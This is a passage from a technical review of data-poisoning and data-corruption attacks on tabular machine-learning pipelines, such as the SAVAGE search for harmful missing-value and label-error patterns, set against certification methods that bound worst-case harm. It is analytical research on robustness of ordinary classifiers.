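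### Larger tables and newer methods

A large training table doesn't seem to protect a model from these corruptions. A search on all 3.2 million rows of HMDA would have taken an estimated 17.8 hours, so Zhu and colleagues ran it on a 1% sample. The patterns they found did about the same damage on the full table, and the worst lowered the AUC by more than 0.15. On a sample of 30,000 rows, the search took about 7 minutes for mean imputation and 24 minutes for DiffPrep.

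The choice of models is a more serious limit. The neural network has only ten hidden units, and the models don't include boosted trees, which many people would try first on tables like these. Adult comes from the 1994 census, and researchers have used it for decades. All the results come from one team, which built the search system, picked the tables and set the budgets. The collapse at large budgets is too big to be an artefact of those choices, but the ranking of the cleaning methods might well change with other tables.

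Newer studies test better models, but with milder errors. Berti-Equille gave the tabular foundation model TabPFN v2 ten tables with 15% of the values missing completely at random. Its average accuracy was 0.841 without cleaning and 0.843 with the best cleaning strategy. A fixed routine of mean imputation and rescaling reduced it to 0.807. In a separate test with logistic regression, a reimplementation of DiffPrep lowered accuracy by 1.3 points compared with no cleaning. A modern model may therefore need no cleaning when values are missing completely at random, but this is little evidence about cases where whether a value is missing depends on the label.

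Results on wrong labels are also encouraging but limited. *TabPFN* (2025) found that the model nearly matched the best possible classifier with 30% label noise, provided it had at least 5,000 training rows, but the noise followed fixed recipes and the data were artificial. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) also used synthetic disturbances, such as irrelevant columns and a varying share of wrong labels. The intrusion-detection experiments by Nassiri and colleagues come closer to a SAVAGE pattern, because all flipped labels belonged to one class. With 5% flipped, accuracy on one of these very easy tables was still 0.999 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.991 for TabICL.

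*One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) presents a newer imputation method, TabImpute, a pretrained model tested on 42 tables with 11 patterns of missing values. In several patterns, whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. The researchers also trained specialised versions on one pattern each, and all but two ranked first or second among the specialised versions on their own pattern. These versions would help a data owner who knows why values are missing. The benchmark measures how close the filled-in values are to the true ones, not how they affect a model trained on them.

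*QuAIL* tested a training method on 50 tables with clean test data. The method takes a reliability score for each column and limits how much the model adjusts to the unreliable ones. *QuAIL* corrupted about 10% of the cells, once at random and once so that extreme values and rare categories went missing more often. The method raised a neural network's F1 score by an average of 1% under random errors and 1.9% under value-dependent ones. The labels stayed correct, and no error depended on them.

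## Found patterns compared with random errors, hand-written patterns and earlier attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with random errors, patterns other researchers wrote by hand, and two kinds of poisoning attack. SAVAGE did the most damage in almost every comparison, but some of the comparisons gave it an advantage.

### How robustness tests usually choose errors

In most robustness tests, a person picks the errors. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) is a software library in which the user chooses a column, a type of error, the share of rows to damage, and which of Rubin's three mechanisms decides where the errors fall. The error types include missing values, swapped columns, noise and wrong units, such as seconds recorded as milliseconds.

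JENGA corrupts the rows that a trained model has to predict and leaves the training table clean. In one real case behind the library, an engineer's code replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. Schelter and colleagues also applied 250 random corruptions to the data of a model that predicts whether shoppers found a product review helpful, to test whether automatic data checks would catch the harmful ones. 136 of them crashed the model or lowered its AUC by more than 3%, and the checks missed 48 of those. Random errors are harmful here because they directly corrupt the inputs to predictions.

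Arif Khan and colleagues, whose scenarios for missing values came up earlier, wrote their patterns in three steps:

1. They started from complete tables and picked the columns to damage, using each column's correlation with the label and its importance to a model.
2. They kept the choice plausible. In the diabetes table, for example, they left blood pressure complete and hid answers about family history, sleep, exercise and regular medicine, which patients might withhold.
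3. They set the probabilities of a gap by hand, usually with higher rates for disadvantaged groups where the gaps depended on other columns.

The experiments included missing values in both the training and the test rows, sometimes with a different mechanism in each. The 2024 version of the study covered 20,952 pipelines, and the published 2025 version covers 29,736, with 15 ways of handling missing values, seven tables and six types of model.

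No method for handling missing values was best in every case. Deleting incomplete rows was the worst choice, and on the small diabetes table it lowered F1 by up to 0.1. Three methods that predict the missing values with machine learning usually did best, but simple ones were often competitive. On the largest table, the slowest method took 29 hours to train, while filling gaps with the median or the most common value took about a second. Methods designed for values missing not at random did no better than others on such values. The accuracy of the filled-in values also did not predict the accuracy of the final model well.

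Most methods other than deletion held up well as more training values went missing, which conflicts with the SAVAGE results. They lost only about 5% in F1 on the diabetes table even when 50% of values were missing.

Testers can also use values that are already missing from the data. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) evaluates imputation methods on both real and artificial missing values. Using real missing values guarantees realism but covers only faults that have already happened.

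### The diabetes table

Zhu and colleagues tested the optimistic conclusion by running SAVAGE on the same table of 905 Indian patients. They let it hide training values in any pattern, while values in the test rows were missing completely at random. At a 10% budget, SAVAGE chose the pattern described earlier, which selects diagnosed patients with few pregnancies and no family history of diabetes.

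| Share of rows affected | F1, hand-written pattern | F1, SAVAGE pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Arif Khan and colleagues tried five patterns and, according to Zhu and colleagues, reported the best F1 among the five. Zhu and colleagues therefore reran all five, and none brought F1 below 0.86.

The difference at 10% is small in absolute terms. If the test set has 270 rows, 75 of them patients with diabetes, and the model raises no false alarms, an F1 of 0.88 means that it finds 59 of the 75, and 0.81 means that it finds 51. SAVAGE picked its pattern using scores on the test rows, so luck may account for some of the eight-patient difference. At 30%, the model would find 58 patients under the hand-written pattern and about 16 under SAVAGE's, a difference too large for luck to explain.

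### How much does the label explain?

Unlike the hand-written patterns, SAVAGE's pattern uses the label. It can also hide nearly every value in a group, whereas the hand-written patterns spread missing values so thinly that, at the 30% rate, when missingness depends on the hidden value, even the worst-affected group keeps three quarters of its values. SAVAGE also tunes its bounds, while Arif Khan and colleagues set theirs once.

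The 1,000-row loan table shows how these differences can interact. The pipeline fills gaps in X with the median, and the results below are the model's AUC on clean test rows. "Thin" means a gap has a 25% chance in one group and a 5% chance in the other, as in the hand-written patterns. "Tuned" means the worst pattern and probability within an error budget of 35%, as in the earlier example.

| | Gaps depend on X only | Gaps may depend on the label |
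|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tuned | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The label and the tuning do no harm separately, but together they reverse the model's predictions. If the same is true of the diabetes table, the gap can't meaningfully be divided into a share due to the label and a share due to the tuning.

Real tables have more columns and are probably less clear-cut. In the earlier Employee experiment, dozens of patterns that lacked the label or the hidden column still lowered the AUC by 0.16 or more. On the diabetes table, Zhu and colleagues ran only two of the four combinations, thin patterns without the label and tuned patterns with it. The other two, a search that bans the label and hand-written patterns that use it, would be quick to run on only 905 rows.

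Arif Khan and colleagues also had a different goal, which was to rank imputation methods under conditions that people might plausibly create. A mild average case suits that purpose. Their results are misleading only if a reader takes "robust to more missing values" to cover every kind of missing value.

### Random errors and random patterns

On the Adult table, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random corruptions within each budget and kept the worst. With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.85 at budgets of 10%, 30% and 50%.

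Taking the worst of 100 random corruptions hardly helps because large random samples are very similar. Suppose that hiding a value in one particular tenth of Adult's 45,000 rows would ruin the model. A random corruption of 4,500 rows would take about 10% of its rows from that group, and in 100 draws the share would rarely fall outside 9–11%, whereas a pattern can take all 4,500 rows from the group.

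A stronger baseline used random patterns instead of random rows. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random sets of attributes, tuned the bounds and probability for each set as SAVAGE does, and kept the worst result. At a 50% budget, the AUC was 0.80 with mean imputation and 0.81 with BoostClean, compared with 0.39 and 0.46 for SAVAGE's patterns. Random patterns harmed H2O most, lowering its AUC to 0.61, but SAVAGE's patterns lowered it to 0.32.

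The random-pattern baseline may be weaker than it looks. If Adult has its usual 14 attributes and each had an even chance of entering a pattern, a typical pattern would contain about seven and would select very few rows unless the search found wide bounds for all of them. About half of the patterns would also lack the label. Random patterns with two or three attributes, always including the label and the hidden column, would better measure how much the beam search contributes.

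Tuning the bounds and probability seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE's method for choosing these values with random choice on 20 random sets of attributes. SAVAGE's method consistently found more harmful settings, especially for the most dangerous sets.

### Gradient attacks on Adult

Back-gradient optimization and Gradient Canceling use gradients to craft poisoned rows. Zhu and colleagues compared them with SAVAGE on the Adult dataset, where SAVAGE could only hide values. The pipeline included BoostClean, and the table shows the final model's AUC.

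| Attack | Logistic regression, 10% | 30% | 50% | Neural network, 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Back-gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gradient Canceling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

SAVAGE has a large lead at 10% and 30%. On logistic regression at 50%, its lead is only 0.03, which is too small to be meaningful because SAVAGE's own results for the same table, model, cleaning tool and budget differ by 0.04 (0.42 here and 0.46 in the cleaning experiments). On the neural network, the lead is still large at 50%, but SAVAGE's scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

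The test favoured the gradient attacks in one respect, because the budget counts rows and a gradient attack may change many values per row, while SAVAGE hides only one. An attacker who can edit a cell can also enter the value that the pipeline would have put into a gap. As long as the cleaning step leaves such cells alone, the best edits must do at least as much harm as the best gaps. The gradient attacks therefore lost because they did not find the harmful edits, not because missing values do more harm than false ones.

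Zhu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the attacks choosing rows at random to modify. Giving a gradient attack the rows that SAVAGE selected would be an easy test of this explanation.

Other conditions favoured SAVAGE:

- **The data.** Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling on images, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly. Many of Adult's columns are categories. Back-gradient optimization had at least worked on two tables, as described earlier.
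- **The pipeline.** Muñoz-González and colleagues designed their attack for models trained with gradient-based procedures. BoostClean chooses its own repairs before the model trains, so rows tuned for a plain logistic regression meet a different model. SAVAGE runs the whole pipeline in every trial and adapts to it.
- **The rows.** Lu and colleagues retrain the victim on the clean table plus the poisoned rows, and their equations assume an intact clean table. Zhu and colleagues describe the attacks as modifying existing points, which is a different task.
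- **The score.** SAVAGE minimized the reported AUC directly. Back-gradient optimization raises the loss, and Gradient Canceling steers the model towards bad parameters.

The difference in metric may matter a great deal, because an attack can sharply lower a model's accuracy without changing its AUC. In the loan table, the clean model gives the two groups scores of 0.80 and 0.20. If an attack lowers these to 0.35 and 0.03, the model predicts that nobody will repay, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Its AUC stays the same because the order of the two groups hasn't changed.

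SAVAGE searches on the final test rows, which probably inflates its measured damage by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a table as large as Adult, far less than its lead at 10%.

The comparison is still useful to someone whose pipeline includes BoostClean, because they care about damage to that pipeline. It supports the claim that a gradient attack on the bare model would miss a serious weakness, but it is weak evidence that searching over patterns beats gradients in general. It is also unclear whether the gradient attacks ran at full strength. At a 10% budget on Adult, Gradient Canceling lowered the logistic regression's AUC by only 0.06, while it did far more damage on images of digits with less poison. Some of this difference is expected, because the images had many more columns to exploit.

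### The attack on subgroups

The preprint of the SAVAGE paper includes another comparison that the published version omits. Zhu and colleagues picked 20 subgroups of Adult at random and attacked each with the method of Jagielski and colleagues, which adds mislabelled rows to the chosen subgroup. They then used SAVAGE to introduce the same number of label errors anywhere in the table, aiming to lower the AUC inside that subgroup. They report that SAVAGE always reduced the AUC more, and by over twice as much in more than 90% of cases.

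They attribute this to SAVAGE's freedom to place errors outside the target group. This freedom is an advantage, but two features of the test could produce a similar result without it.

A flipped label has more effect than an added row because it removes a correct example as well as adding a wrong one. In the loan table, the subgroup attack described earlier needs 301 added rows to make non-repayment the majority outcome among applicants with a steady job, while flipping labels takes only 151 changes. With the same number of errors, SAVAGE's flips therefore have about twice the effect of the subgroup attack's added rows in this example.

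The choice of AUC may matter even more. The subgroup attack pushes the whole group towards the wrong label. In the loan table, the 301 added rows cause 60 points of target damage, the measure that Jagielski and colleagues used. But the AUC inside the group, the measure used in this comparison, is 0.5 before and after the attack, because the model gives all the group's members the same score. Models with more attributes do rank people within a group, but an attack that shifts all their scores together would still look weak by AUC.

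Using the same test rows for the search and the reported results also matters more in small groups. If a subgroup has 20 test rows, half of them positive, a measured AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11. SAVAGE's search can favor patterns that look more harmful because of that noise, while the subgroup attack is built without the test rows.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would split the test rows for every attack, as suggested earlier for SAVAGE, and aim all the attacks at the same score. Gradient attacks need a smooth substitute for AUC, such as a loss that penalizes each negative case ranked above a positive one. The test would report both accuracy and AUC, so that readers could see when an attack harms only one.

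The attacks would also need to be allowed the same kinds of changes. If SAVAGE alters existing labels, the attack it is compared with should too, and the budget should count cells as well as rows. Each attack should get a similar number of pipeline runs. With ten candidate attributes and 50 trials for each, SAVAGE would use 500 runs in its first round alone, whereas the random baseline had 100 draws. More draws might turn up more harmful random patterns, though they would make little difference for random errors.

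The test should be run both with and without the cleaning step. Without cleaning, the gradient attacks would face the kind of model they were designed for, and the researchers could check that the attacks roughly match their published strength. With cleaning, the gradient attacker should at least know which cleaning tool the victim uses and be able to tune against a smooth approximation of it.

Zhu and colleagues also left out the closest comparison for missing values, a version of BLAMM designed to worsen test performance. It could choose a separate probability for every row, while SAVAGE must use one readable pattern. If BLAMM did much more damage on the same table, the difference would show how much harm SAVAGE misses by keeping its patterns simple. For label errors in decision trees, where gradients don't help, the natural comparison is Timber, a greedy search for harmful label flips.

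## Proving that no corruption of a given kind can do more harm

A harmful corruption found by SAVAGE shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search doesn't show that the pipeline is safe. A certificate proves that no corruption of a given kind can do more than a stated amount of harm.

For the 1,000-row loan table, this can be proved by hand. Suppose someone flips f₁ labels where X = 1 and f₂ labels where X = 0. The share of positives is at least (400 − f₁)/500 in the first group and at most (100 + f₂)/500 in the second. The first share stays larger if f₁ + f₂ is below 300, so no set of 299 or fewer flips can change the AUC of 0.80. 300 flips can produce a tie, and the attack from the first section reversed the model with 301. The worst case for this table is therefore known exactly.

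A certificate for a large set of corruptions also holds for every smaller set inside it. The proof doesn't require label errors to follow a pattern, so it covers any pattern SAVAGE could express that flips fewer than 300 labels. But the large set also includes scattered errors that no real process would produce, so the bound can be too pessimistic about realistic ones.

### Describing the possible errors

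Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, automated this kind of proof. The user of their tool, Antidote-P, describes the suspected errors with three operations:

- MISS: up to m rows are absent from the table.
- FLIP: up to l labels are wrong.
- FAKE: up to k rows in the table don't belong there.

The user can combine these operations and limit each to a group, such as women with a negative label. The group corresponds to SAVAGE's pattern, but the user has to choose it.

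Antidote-P starts from the recorded table and considers every table that could be the true one, whereas SAVAGE starts from a clean table and damages it. This makes no difference for flipped labels, but to bound the harm from deleting rows of a clean table, the user needs Antidote-P's FAKE operation, which removes rows, rather than MISS, which adds them. Antidote-P has no operation that hides single cells.

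For one test row at a time, the tool tries to prove that every possible table leads to the same prediction. It can't train a tree on each table, because there are too many. With 1,000 women in the table and up to 1% of their labels wrong, there are more than 10²³ possible tables. MISS allows infinitely many if a column can hold any number.

### One split with absent rows

Antidote-P instead trains a single tree on intervals. Suppose the loan table lacks up to 100 rows. The X = 1 side of a split has 400 positives out of 500. Their share is lowest if all 100 absent rows belong on this side and are negative, and highest if all 100 are positive:

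lowest: 400 / (500 + 100) = 0.67

highest: (400 + 100) / (500 + 100) = 0.83

Because the whole interval lies above one half, a tree that splits on X predicts repayment for applicants with a steady job, no matter which rows are missing.

The absent rows might also make the tree choose a different split. A tree learner scores each possible split and picks the one with the lowest score. The score is higher when the labels on each side are more mixed. Each side contributes its number of rows times 2p(1 − p), where p is its share of positives, and the score is the sum of the two. Antidote-P computes an interval for each split's score and drops a split only if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of some other split. It certifies the prediction if all remaining splits lead to the same label.

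Suppose the table also has a useless attribute Z, with 250 positives out of 500 on each side.

| Split | Cost in the recorded table | Interval from the published formulas | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 320 | 222 to 667 | 320 to 436 |
| Z | 500 | 347 to 817 | 500 to 550 |

The computed intervals overlap, so the tool has to keep Z as a possible split. The share of positives on either side of Z could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58, so the tool leaves the prediction undecided. In fact, X always scores better than Z, and no allowed corruption can change the prediction.

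The intervals are too wide because the formulas let p and 1 − p vary independently and count all 100 absent rows on both sides of a split. With at most 34 absent rows, the intervals separate and the certificate succeeds. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that could change, but it fails to certify many predictions that could not change.

### How many predictions it certified

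Meyer and colleagues tested trees with two levels of splits on Adult and one level on two smaller datasets, COMPAS and one on drug use. Each figure is the percentage of test predictions that were certified, and the column headings give the maximum number of errors as a share of the training rows.

| Table and type of error | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, absent rows | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
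| Adult, flipped labels | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| Adult, flips only among women with a negative label | 98.6 | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.8 |
| COMPAS, flipped labels | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Drug use, flipped labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |

A dash means the tool ran out of memory at 96 GB. On Adult, 0.4% is about 130 labels, far below the budgets of 5% and more at which SAVAGE caused damage. The certified share also falls as trees get deeper. With 0.1% of labels flipped, it dropped on the drug table from 94.5% for one level of splits to 8.5% for three.

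A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof only shows that the corruption can't change it. The tree trained on clean Adult data is 83% accurate. If 95.8% of its predictions are certified against flipping 0.05% of the labels, at least 78.8% are both certified and correct, so those flips can't push accuracy below about 79%. At 0.4%, the same reasoning guarantees only 18% accuracy, which is worthless. The certificates apply to predicted labels and don't bound AUC.

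With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for White women and none for Black people. Random tests also changed more predictions for Black people, so the difference probably comes at least partly from the data.

### All models from an uncertain table

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of its four authors with SAVAGE, presents Zorro, an earlier system that handles uncertain cells. If a column ranges from 0 to 10, Zorro writes a missing value as 5 + 5ε, where ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Each missing cell gets its own symbol, and Zorro trains on these expressions instead of on numbers.

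Symbols record where a value came from, so subtracting 5 + 5ε from itself gives exactly 0, whereas subtracting the interval [0, 10] from itself gives [−10, 10]. This avoids the kind of loose bounds that p and 1 − p caused in the tree.

In the one-parameter regression from the section on individual rows, the clean rows give w = 9/9, and adding a row with feature x and label y changes this to w = (9 + xy)/(9 + x²). If x = 1 and the label is an unknown ε between −1 and 1, then w = 0.9 + 0.1ε. Every possible model lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the bound is exact because labels of −1 and 1 produce those two values.

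If x itself is unknown, the formula contains ε² and a division. Zorro avoids the division by using gradient descent, and it replaces each product of symbols with a new symbol. This makes the set of models larger than it should be, because ε² is never negative but the new symbol can go down to −1. Zorro also merges symbols to stop the expressions from growing exponentially, which enlarges the set again. It then solves for a set of models that another training step would leave unchanged. Zhu, Feng and colleagues proved that this set contains every model that a possible table could produce.

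The method covers only linear regression, with or without a penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression). It considers every table that could result from filling the gaps with values inside each column's range, without running an imputation method. The user can narrow a range to the spread of values that several imputation methods give, on the assumption that the true value lies within that spread.

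Zorro bounds the effect of gaps that are already in the table, whereas SAVAGE searches for the cells that would do the most harm if they went missing. Zorro's published encoding can't express "any 100 of these 1,000 cells", so the user would have to mark all 1,000 as uncertain, which would probably make the bound useless.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

For label errors and altered rows, the strongest recent result is a method for computing the exact worst case. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the test predictions as one optimization problem. The solver tracks the most harmful attack found so far and an upper limit on the harm any attack can do. When the harm from that attack equals the limit, no other attack can do more.

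The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training rows. On an artificial table of 100 rows, the solver finished within an hour only for five or fewer flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound, but not an exact one. The guarantee also holds only for one random starting point and one order of the training rows.

Faster methods, such as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), carry bounds on the parameters through each training step and scale to larger models. On the small tables of Sosnin and colleagues, methods of this kind could guarantee only 0% accuracy.

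*Abstract Gradient Training* also describes an older approach for owners willing to change the model. They split the table into parts, train a separate model on each and take a majority vote. Each corrupted row affects only one model's vote. If 90 of 101 models predict repayment, corrupting 39 rows can flip at most 39 votes, which still leaves a majority of 51 to 50. This guarantee holds for any pipeline, even one with median imputation, as long as the imputation is done separately within each part. But withstanding the corruption of 5% of Adult's 45,000 rows, or 2,250 rows, would take more than 4,500 parts of about ten rows each.

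In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many labels an attacker must flip to change one prediction. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so probably no fast method can always do it. They computed bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the table into chunks, solved each chunk exactly and added up the results. For the upper bound, they trained a classifier on many extra copies of the test row with the wrong label and counted the original labels it contradicted. On a census table of 80,136 rows, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542.

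The lower number is a certificate only under the paper's definition, which requires a linear rule that fits every label after the flips. Real training tolerates some errors. In the loan table, 151 flips make the model predict that applicants with a steady job won't repay, but the definition requires 500 because all the labels within each group have to agree. The upper number doesn't guarantee success either. On the census table, only 33% of the targeted predictions came out as intended after the attacker made those flips and retrained the model.

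*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) proves an error bound for a new boosting method under any pattern of label errors. The bound worsens as the error rate varies more between rows, while evenly spread errors do almost no harm if the training set is large enough. The bound describes the method's general performance. It doesn't certify a particular table or cover existing tools such as XGBoost.

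For selection bias, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how badly a model could perform when developers have little data on the population it will serve. In tests on hospital records, the estimate identified real cases of selection bias that could cause harm. But it relies on a heuristic, so the true worst case could exceed it. For missing cells, Zorro seems to be the newest certificate.

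### Certificates and search compared

| Method | Models covered | Imputation | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVAGE | Any pipeline | Runs the real method | Unknown distance from the worst case | 7 to 24 minutes for a search on 30,000 rows |
| Meyer and colleagues | Shallow decision trees | Not covered | Loose above a fraction of a percent of errors | Up to 87 minutes and 60 GB for one prediction on Adult |
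| Zorro | Linear and ridge regression | Any fill within the range, for existing gaps | Close when uncertainty is small | Ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Linear models in the tests | Not covered | Exact if the solver finishes | Over an hour for six flips in 100 rows |

No certificate here covers the pipelines that SAVAGE damaged most, in which a cleaning tool repairs the table before an ordinary classifier trains on it. Median imputation is difficult for interval methods for the same reason that gradients fail on it. If the adversary could hide enough cells to move the median of a binary column, the filled-in value could be 0 or 1, and the method must allow for both.

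### The gap between the bounds

Suppose a search lowers a model's accuracy from 83% to 75%, and a certificate guarantees at least 70%. If 70% is acceptable, the owner doesn't need to search further. If 75% is too low, the owner has to fix the pipeline, and a better certificate wouldn't help. If the requirement is 72%, the owner needs a stronger search or a tighter proof to find out whether corruption can push accuracy below that.

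A wide gap alone doesn't show which of the two methods is inaccurate. Some of the gap may remain even if both are perfect, because SAVAGE is limited to readable patterns while most certificates allow errors in any rows. SAVAGE also limits the average number of errors, whereas a certificate limits the actual number.

Meyer and colleagues randomly flipped labels in COMPAS in 10,000 different ways and checked whether the prediction for each of 100 test rows ever changed.

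| Labels flipped, at most | Certified as safe | Changed by a random corruption | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 15% | 82.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 32% | 68.0% |

Most predictions were undecided at every level. Random flips are a weak attack, so a search over patterns, or a greedy search like Timber, would probably have changed more predictions and left fewer undecided.

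Zhu, Feng and colleagues came closer to a full comparison for linear regression. On small problems, they trained a model on every possible table and compared the true range of the loss with Zorro's range and with the range from 1,000 random tables. The range from random tables was too narrow. Zorro's was too wide, by a little when the uncertainty was small and by more as it grew.

Nobody seems to have run SAVAGE and a certification method on the same table with the same model and budget. Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE only with other ways of choosing errors. Label flips in the Adult dataset, with a shallow decision tree as the model, would suit both SAVAGE and the certifier Antidote-P, but Antidote-P ran out of memory at a budget of 0.7% of the labels, well below SAVAGE's smallest published budgets.
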